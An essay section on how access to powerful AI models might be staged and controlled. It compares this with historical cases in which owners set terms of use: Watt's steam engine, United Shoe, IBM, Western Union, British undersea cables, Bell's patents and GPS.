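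A developer can also share what a model finds without sharing the model. Anthropic's free scanning service sends possible flaws directly to the maintainers of important open-source projects. The maintainers become safer without gaining a tool for attack, but Anthropic still decides whose code to scan.

### Software can be patched, but people can't

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, and users can often install it in minutes. If an attack succeeds, a company with good backups can usually restore its systems. The evidence of 2026 therefore favours giving hacking AI to defenders first and to everyone else after a few months, with help for those who update slowly. A much longer delay would do little good, since an open-weight equivalent would arrive anyway and small organisations would lack a useful defence in the meantime.

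Biological defences take much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain began public vaccinations that December. This was exceptionally fast, and most people in poor countries waited far longer. AI may speed up vaccine design, but companies still have to run trials, build factories and deliver doses. Countries that receive vaccines first also gain power, since a government with spare doses can demand concessions from one without any.

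Toner's suggestions for biology include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, vaccines that work against many related viruses, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these take years to put in place. When Toner wrote in 2025, the buffer for help with known pathogens already seemed to have begun, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

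Biological attackers also face more obstacles than hackers, since even perfect instructions don't provide materials or practical skill. This makes narrow restrictions more useful than they are for hacking. A provider can refuse the most dangerous biological requests, let vetted scientists apply for exceptions, and still rent out the model for nearly everything else. But users can remove these filters from an open-weight model, so governments need to have the stockpiles and monitoring ready before such a model can help with the most dangerous requests.

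## Historical cases: who could use earlier general-purpose technologies, and on whose terms

AI companies have sold access to strong models for only a few years, which is too short to show how an owner's control over a technology ends or who benefits afterwards. The owners of earlier technologies also had to decide who could use them, and historians can use decades of records to compare what happened before and after the terms changed.

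Most of the technologies in the table eventually served many industries. Shoe machinery served only one, but its owner rented it out on terms similar to an AI provider's.

| Technology | Who could use it | Who set the terms | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's steam engine | Mines that paid a share of their fuel savings | Boulton and Watt, under a patent | The patent ended in 1800 |
| Shoe machinery | Shoemakers who signed a lease | United Shoe Machinery | A court made the company offer its machines for sale in 1953 |
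| IBM's business machines | Customers who signed a lease | IBM | IBM agreed in 1956 to sell them as well |
| American telegraph | Anyone who paid | Western Union | Telegrams from its files reached the press after the 1876 election |
| Undersea cables | Anyone who paid, in peacetime | Mostly British companies | Britain cut Germany's cables in 1914 |
| Bell's inventions | Companies with a licence | AT&T | AT&T opened the transistor to licensees in 1952 and most other patents in 1956 |
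| GPS | Anyone with a receiver, at reduced accuracy | The US government | The government stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 |

### Watt's steam engine: paying with a share of the savings

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall used steam engines to pump out water, but their coal had to come by sea from Wales. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, used much less coal than older engines. Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot with a bushel of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) puts the duty of the best older engines at 7 to 10 million. Watt's engines reached 18 million at first and later 26 million.

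Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, made their profit from use of the engine. A mine paid for the parts and construction, then gave the partners a third of the value of the coal it saved each year. In 1778, a committee tested two older engines at Poldice mine to settle how much coal such an engine would have burned. *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine*, by William Pole (1844), reprints the committee's report. The partners also offered to accept a single payment based on ten years of savings.

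Suppose a mine with an older engine of 9 million duty spent £1,000 a year on coal. A Watt engine of 26 million duty would do the same work with £346 worth of coal, a saving of £654. Boulton and Watt would receive £218 and the mine would keep £436, from which it would have to recover the cost of the engine.

The mine owners thus kept two-thirds of the fuel savings. They were happy with this at first but later saw the charges as oppressive. The fees were highest in winter, when there was most water to pump and the mines produced least, and owners learned how much they owed only when payment was due.

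Control over improvements caused as much resentment as the price. Watt's patent covered every engine that cooled its steam in a separate condenser, and Boulton and Watt refused to license it to other engineers. Jonathan Hornblower developed a promising rival design in 1781 but couldn't perfect it without infringing the patent. Some mines installed unlicensed engines. After a long legal dispute, the courts upheld the patent in 1799, a year before it expired. Cornish mines then stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt.

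Mine owners who fell out with Boulton and Watt still had their engines. The partners had to find a pirate engine and persuade a court to act against it, which took years. A company that rents out AI can cut off a customer remotely.

Free access took about a decade to speed up progress. During that time, mine owners enjoyed not having to pay and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design and performance of every engine. Around the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine that he chose not to patent, and other engineers copied and improved it. From 1821 to the early 1840s, the average duty rose from 28 million to over 50 million, and the duty of the best engines rose from 47 million to over 100 million. Cornish engineers took out less than 2% of British steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852, although they were probably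 the most active engineering community in the country.

Nuvolari credits the open reports for much of this improvement and explains why rivals shared their results. Investors usually owned parts of several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, so good published results helped engineers get their next job. Nobody could yet calculate how well a new design would work, so each mine's experience was useful to the others.

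The reports may deserve only part of the credit, because mining was also expanding and mines were buying many new engines. Historians also disagree about how much harm the patent did. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) mentions the common accusation that Watt blocked high-pressure engines for years, but also cites work that takes a more favourable view of him. The slack decade after 1800 suggests that the patent's expiry was not enough, and that users also needed a reason to share what they learned.

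### United Shoe: easy to rent, hard to leave

By the 1940s the United Shoe Machinery Corporation offered more than 300 types of machine, and a factory might need as many as 100 of them to make a shoe. *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall and Elzinga, 2002) reports that the company supplied 91% of the major machines in American shoe factories in 1949. The company refused to sell its most important machines.

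The US government sued United Shoe Machinery in 1947, and the trial produced an unusually detailed account of what it was like to rent machines from a dominant supplier. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* (1953), Judge Charles Wyzanski of the federal district court in Massachusetts found that renting had made it easy to become a shoe manufacturer. A new manufacturer paid a deposit but didn't have to buy the machines. Repairs were included, and everyone who used the same machines for the same process paid roughly the same per pair of shoes. There were about 1,300 small factories in 1950. Many of the 40 largest manufacturers, which together made about 40% of the country's shoes, had started small under this system.

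Offering customers equal terms did not reduce United's power over them. A standard lease lasted ten years and required the customer to use the machine to its full capacity, but United enforced this rule only against customers who used a competitor's machine for the work. Customers who returned a machine early also paid more if they were replacing it with a competitor's. For example, if a machine rented for $20 a month and had five years left on its lease, the customer could replace it with another United machine at no extra charge. Replacing it with a competitor's machine added $300, a quarter of the remaining $1,200 in rent, to the usual return fees.

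United also learned what shoemakers needed from its 828 travelling repair staff, who visited factories constantly, and this helped it design new machines. A competitor with a few customers could not learn nearly as much. Even so, United rejected an important idea, a way of attaching soles with cement, which a much smaller company called Compo then made practical.

United did not get extraordinarily rich. In the late 1940s its yearly profit after tax was between 6% and 9% of its assets. Wyzanski suspected that the chief reward of monopoly was often a quiet life, and warned that power used mildly in the past could pass into worse hands. Almost no shoemakers complained at the trial, and Wyzanski could not tell whether they were satisfied or afraid to testify against a supplier they depended on.

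Wyzanski ordered United to offer every leased machine for sale, limit leases to five years, charge separately for repairs and license its patents. He still allowed leasing because a substantial number of factories could not have afforded to buy their machines and would probably have closed without it.

Over the next ten years, factories bought about 53,000 machines that they had been leasing, and a second-hand market developed. United's share of revenue from shoe machinery fell from about 85% to 62%. But the average price of a lease rose, and United's return on its shareholders' money hardly changed. Crandall and Elzinga suspect that United kept prices high so that enough competitors would enter the market to satisfy the court. In 1968 the Supreme Court decided that the remedy had not gone far enough, and United had to sell about a third of its assets.

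It is therefore uncertain whether the remedy helped shoemakers. Crandall and Elzinga consider it a failure, though both had advised Microsoft on antitrust matters and wrote while it was fighting a similar lawsuit. Blair and Herndon (2004), in *United Shoe Machinery Revisited*, go further, arguing that most of United's practices had been good for competition. The fall in United's market share does show that some customers were ready to leave once leaving became cheaper.

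### IBM: the right to buy and to experiment

IBM rented out tabulating machines, which counted and sorted information on punched cards. Its leases required customers to use IBM's own cards until the Supreme Court upheld an order against this condition in *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1936). In 1952 the government sued again. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination* (1996), the government alleged that IBM refused to sell its machines, limited what customers could use them for, and restricted experiments and attachments. If a customer broke the ban on experiments and invented something, IBM claimed rights to the invention. By 1955 IBM was also refusing to sell its computers.

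In a 1956 settlement, IBM agreed to sell its machines on terms not substantially worse for the customer than a lease. It could no longer generally forbid experiments or demand to know what customers used their computers for. It also had to supply manuals to owners, and spare parts to both owners and independent repair firms. Customers who rent an AI model lack these rights, among others.

The settlement did little to reduce IBM's dominance. IBM's share of the punched card market fell from about 90% to 53% by 1962, but computers were already replacing the machines that used the cards, and IBM's share of installed computers rose. According to Crandall and Elzinga, competition from minicomputers and personal computers eventually weakened IBM, which the parties to the settlement had not anticipated.

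Owning a computer also did not make a customer independent of IBM. In 1996, after interviewing more than 100 customers, the Justice Department asked to keep parts of the settlement in force for another five years. Some large organisations had built essential programs for one family of IBM computers and could not yet move all of them elsewhere, so they still depended on IBM 40 years after customers gained the right to buy its machines.

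### Western Union and the election of 1876

United Shoe had to send people into factories to learn what its customers were doing, whereas a telegraph company handled its customers' messages and kept copies.

In the American presidential election of 1876, the Republican Rutherford Hayes beat the Democrat Samuel Tilden by a single electoral vote after weeks of dispute over several states. Both parties relied on the telegraph. The historian Ari Hoogenboom describes how, on election night, when many people thought Tilden had won, the Republican Daniel Sickles telegraphed Republican officials in four contested states to warn them that the Democrats were claiming those states. The warning reached them in time to act on it. Anyone could have paid to send such telegrams, so the Republicans' advantage came from speed rather than special access.

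Some popular histories make the more serious charge that Western Union, which carried most American telegrams and had close ties to the Republican Party, secretly showed Democratic messages to Hayes's side during the dispute. The evidence for this is weak. The company had a motive, and telegrams from its files did leak to the press a few years later. According to American Heritage, they revealed that Democrats had tried to bribe the state boards that counted the votes. But Congress had demanded thousands of telegrams from the company in early 1877, and politicians and their staff had handled the messages before the leak, so the leak doesn't prove that Western Union gave anything to Hayes during the dispute.

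House Democrats set up a committee in 1878 to look for wrongdoing on Hayes's side, which they had a strong motive to find. The committee found nothing of substance against Hayes and did more damage to Tilden. None of these accounts describes Western Union blocking or delaying Democratic messages.

The better-supported lesson is that stored records can expose a network's customers. Both parties used the same network, but one party's private messages became public and helped the other. This could have happened even if Western Union's managers had been neutral. The customers' mistake was sending compromising messages through a company that kept copies, which other people could later demand or steal.

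### Britain's cables in the First World War

The evidence from the First World War is much stronger, because the British government planned its actions and left records of them. British companies owned more than half of the world's undersea telegraph cables in the years before the war, as Daniel Headrick recounts in *The Invisible Weapon* (1991). In peacetime, German merchants could use them at the same price as British merchants.

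In 1911 a British defence committee began planning to cut enemy cables at the start of a war, according to the Naval Submarine League. The Post Office and the navy chose five important German cables in the English Channel as targets. The privately owned Eastern Telegraph group agreed to keep spare cable and repair ships around the empire. On August 5, 1914, the day after Britain declared war, a British ship cut the German cables.

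Germany then had to rely on radio, which anyone could intercept, and on cables that belonged to other countries. Britain also put censors in telegraph stations around the world. GoCertify's *War and 'Censorship'* reports that 580 of these censors read 50,000 messages a day, but GoCertify is a website about computing qualifications and a weak source for these figures.

In the most famous interception, Britain read a German message sent over a neutral country's cable. The United States had let Germany send diplomatic messages over the American government's line, partly in the hope of arranging peace talks. The line passed through Britain, where codebreakers read the messages. In January 1917 they found one from Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain got a second copy in Mexico so it could show the telegram to the Americans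 without admitting it was reading their cable. Zimmermann publicly confirmed that the telegram was real. The United States declared war in April, though German submarine attacks on its ships were also an important reason.

Germany tried to do the same to Britain. It attacked a cable station in the Cocos Islands in November 1914, but the staff had laid a fake cable for the raiders to cut, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford. The British network stayed largely intact because it had spare routes and the navy could protect it. German submarines still did some damage, and in February 1917 one of them cut cables between Britain, Portugal, Gibraltar and the Azores, according to War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth*. By the time the United States joined the war, Britain thought it might be able to spare its new ally the equivalent of 3.9 megabytes a week in each direction,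 about the size of one phone photograph, and only after major repairs.

Control of the cables therefore let Britain isolate enemies, read what neutral countries sent, and decide how much capacity friendly countries received, powers that telegram prices before the war did not reflect.

Britain's use of its control over telegraph cables also gave other countries a reason to build alternatives. After Britain censored cables during the Boer War, which began in 1899, France and Germany laid more of their own. Britain's advantage was large, and ending it took decades and a new technology. Radio gave governments and businesses another alternative after the First World War, and by the 1930s the Depression and competition from shortwave radio had brought the cable companies close to bankruptcy.

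### Bell: opening the patents, keeping the network

AT&T ran most of America's telephone service. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, a job previously done by bulky, unreliable glass tubes.

In 1952 AT&T offered a licence for its transistor patents to any company that paid a $25,000 advance on future royalties. It also ran a nine-day course to teach other companies' engineers how to make transistors. More than 30 companies bought a licence. AT&T was fighting a government lawsuit that aimed to break it up, and its managers didn't want to draw attention to their power by charging high prices. Some of its engineers also hoped to learn from what other companies did with the technology.

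Nagler and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's transistor patents. They compared these counts with those for other companies' patents of the same age and type of technology that had received as many citations before 1952. After the licensing began, citations of the transistor patents rose by about 130% relative to the comparison group. Almost half of the increase came from fields other than the cited patent's own. The researchers can't separate the effect of the licence from that of the training. Some of the inventions might have happened anyway, but later. Few inventions resemble the transistor, so any comparison group is imperfect.

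AT&T settled the lawsuit in 1956. It kept its telephone monopoly but had to stay out of most other industries and license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) studied the 7,820 patents this opened up, 1.3% of all American patents then in force, using a similar comparison with other companies' patents.

| Inventors who built on Bell's patents | Change in citations |
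|---|---|
| All except Bell | +17% |
| Start-ups and individual inventors | +32% |
| Large, old companies | about +6% |
| Anyone working on telephone equipment | No measurable increase |

Small inventors gained most, probably because large companies could already negotiate licences. Bell built less on its own patents afterwards, but the decrease was smaller than everyone else's increase.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI. The lawsuit was about telephone equipment, yet the settlement had no visible effect on invention in that field. Anyone could now use Bell's patents to design a better telephone, but Bell's local companies would not connect it to their lines. Because Bell controlled access to customers, competitors gained little from being able to use its technology. An AI company that released its models but also ran the leading app store, cloud service or phone operating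 system could keep much of its power in the same way.

A standing offer of a licence seems to have mattered more than a lower price. For the transistor patents, Nagler and colleagues found no further increase in citations when the royalties fell to zero in 1956. Companies had mainly needed to know that they could get a licence on fixed terms. This gives some support for renting AI to anyone at a published price rather than negotiating access. But the royalty was already only 2% of a transistor's price by then, so we can infer little about the effect of a high price.

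Crandall and Elzinga take a less favourable view of the settlement. They point out that it kept AT&T out of the computer business for 28 years, although Bell Labs had invented the transistor and later developed the Unix operating system. Without the settlement, AT&T might have become a serious competitor to IBM and Microsoft. Nobody can measure the inventions that this prevented in the way that they can count citations of Bell's patents.

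### GPS: a weaker version for the public

The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS and let anyone receive its civilian signal for free. Until 2000, it added errors to that signal under a policy called Selective Availability. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, while military users had an encrypted signal without the added errors.

This arrangement resembles selling a restricted model while keeping a better one, and people soon found ways around it. A receiver at a known location can measure the error in the signal, and a correction can then be broadcast to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, so one part of the government was counteracting another's policy. During the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, the armed forces had too few military receivers, so many soldiers used civilian ones, and the government temporarily stopped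 adding the errors.

On May 1, 2000, President Bill Clinton ordered the government to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal. The White House said that civilian GPS would become up to ten times more accurate. In many places a driver's receiver could show which street the car was on. In 2007 the government decided to buy future satellites without the ability to degrade the signal worldwide.

The government gave up less power than this might suggest. It kept the encrypted signal for its own forces, and it no longer needed a global restriction because it had developed ways to deny civilian GPS in a particular region during a conflict. The European Union and China built separate systems, partly to avoid depending on a signal controlled by the United States.

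It's hard to say how much the better signal contributed to the economy, because cheaper receivers and the spread of smartphones in the following years also helped navigation apps grow. Still, the owner chose to give the public a much better signal, without a court order, once the restriction had stopped serving its purpose.

### Who gains national power from a technology?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more power by spreading a general-purpose technology across its whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to American firms in many industries adopting machine tools and standardised parts. He considers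 the crucial asset to be a large number of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs. His argument fits the formal model in which the technology and its uses improve each other, and it implies that a country could lose power by keeping its best AI in a few hands.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz proposes adoption-capacity theory to explain why some military innovations spread quickly while others stay with a few countries. In this theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Innovations are cheaper to adopt if each unit costs little or if civilian customers help pay for the underlying technology. Reorganising is harder for institutions that are old, rarely experiment or define their task narrowly.

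| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads quickly | Newer, more flexible groups adopt it first, as with suicide bombing |
| **High cost** | Mostly rich states adopt it, as with nuclear weapons | Very few adopt it, as with aircraft carriers |

The transistor is a useful test of both theories, because an American company invented it and licensed it to almost anyone, including foreigners. Sony, a struggling young Japanese company, took a licence in 1953 and was internationally known for its pocket radios within a few years. By the late 1980s, Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power.

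That didn't happen. Ding's explanation is that American businesses of all kinds adopted computers, while Japan's strength stayed concentrated in electronics and a few other industries. The citations support part of this explanation, since the transistor inspired inventions well outside its own field. But Japan also had a property crash and a banking crisis in the 1990s, and its population was ageing. The United States led in both inventing and using computers and software, so the case can't show which mattered more. Still, it counts against the idea that a country must keep an invention to itself to benefit from it.

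According to Horowitz's theory, the transistor should have spread quickly because it was cheap and had a huge civilian market, and it did. Within 15 years of its invention, almost all new American systems for aircraft navigation and bombing used transistors, as the economist Richard Nelson observed in 1962. Other countries could buy transistors too, but far fewer could build the satellites and guided weapons, and train the staff, needed to turn electronics into accurate long-range attacks. As the theory predicts, the component spread widely while the military power it made possible stayed with a few countries for decades. The theory also predicts that newcomers will adapt more easily than old organisations. Young and small companies did account for a disproportionate share of the inventions that followed AT&T's licensing, though Horowitz was writing about armies, not companies.

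The transistor fits Ding's argument well, because a licensee owned its factory and AT&T could not switch off its transistors. British cables fit it less well, because a country could use them as widely as Britain did and still lose them on the first day of a war. Wide adoption may therefore add most to a country's power when it doesn't leave the country dependent on a rival. A government that adopts rented AI throughout its economy would benefit in peacetime but could be cut off in a conflict, as Germany was in 1914.

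### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

None of these technologies could do most of its users' work. Watt's engine pumped water, but Boulton and Watt could not have run a copper mine with it, and United Shoe did not know how to sell shoes. The owners needed their customers, and this limited how badly the owners could treat them. An owner of transformative AI might need neither its customers nor most of its own staff. Any plan to pass on Democratic telegrams in 1876 would have required clerks to find and copy them, while an AI system could search every message without involving anyone who might object.

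Earlier technologies also improved only as fast as people could think of better designs, even when the technologies themselves helped. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines that supplied fuel for more steam engines, and engineers use computers to design better chips. The average Cornish engine's duty rose by about 2.5% a year after 1821, far more slowly than the price of any given AI ability now falls. The Cornish mines could lose a decade after 1800 and still catch up. If AI takes over the research that improves it, a customer who falls behind for a year may not get that chance, and a court case that takes six years, as the government's case against United Shoe did, may end too late to matter.

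None of the earlier machines could block a particular use. A leased shoe machine stitched whatever the worker put into it, so United needed contracts and visiting staff to enforce its rules, and IBM had to ask its customers what they were using their computers for. An AI provider can use filters to enforce its rules on every request as it arrives. Telegraph censors came closest to this, but a staff of hundreds could read only a small part of what billions of AI users now write. These cases may therefore understate how precisely an AI system's owner could control what customers do with it.

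The choice of cases is also a problem, because historians study the ones that left evidence. Crandall and Elzinga looked at 172 cases in which the US government had won changes in a company's conduct, and chose ten for their importance and the availability of data. Much of what is known about United Shoe comes from lawyers who had access to 40 years of its files, and companies that nobody sued rarely left such a record.

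Secrecy makes this bias worse. Suppose 20 out of 100 network owners secretly read their customers' messages, but only two are ever found out. Historians might then conclude that such abuse is rare. But disputes and scandals attract more attention than decades of ordinary service, so the famous cases could also make owners look worse than they usually are. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so we can't use a count of known cases to estimate how likely an AI company is to abuse its position.
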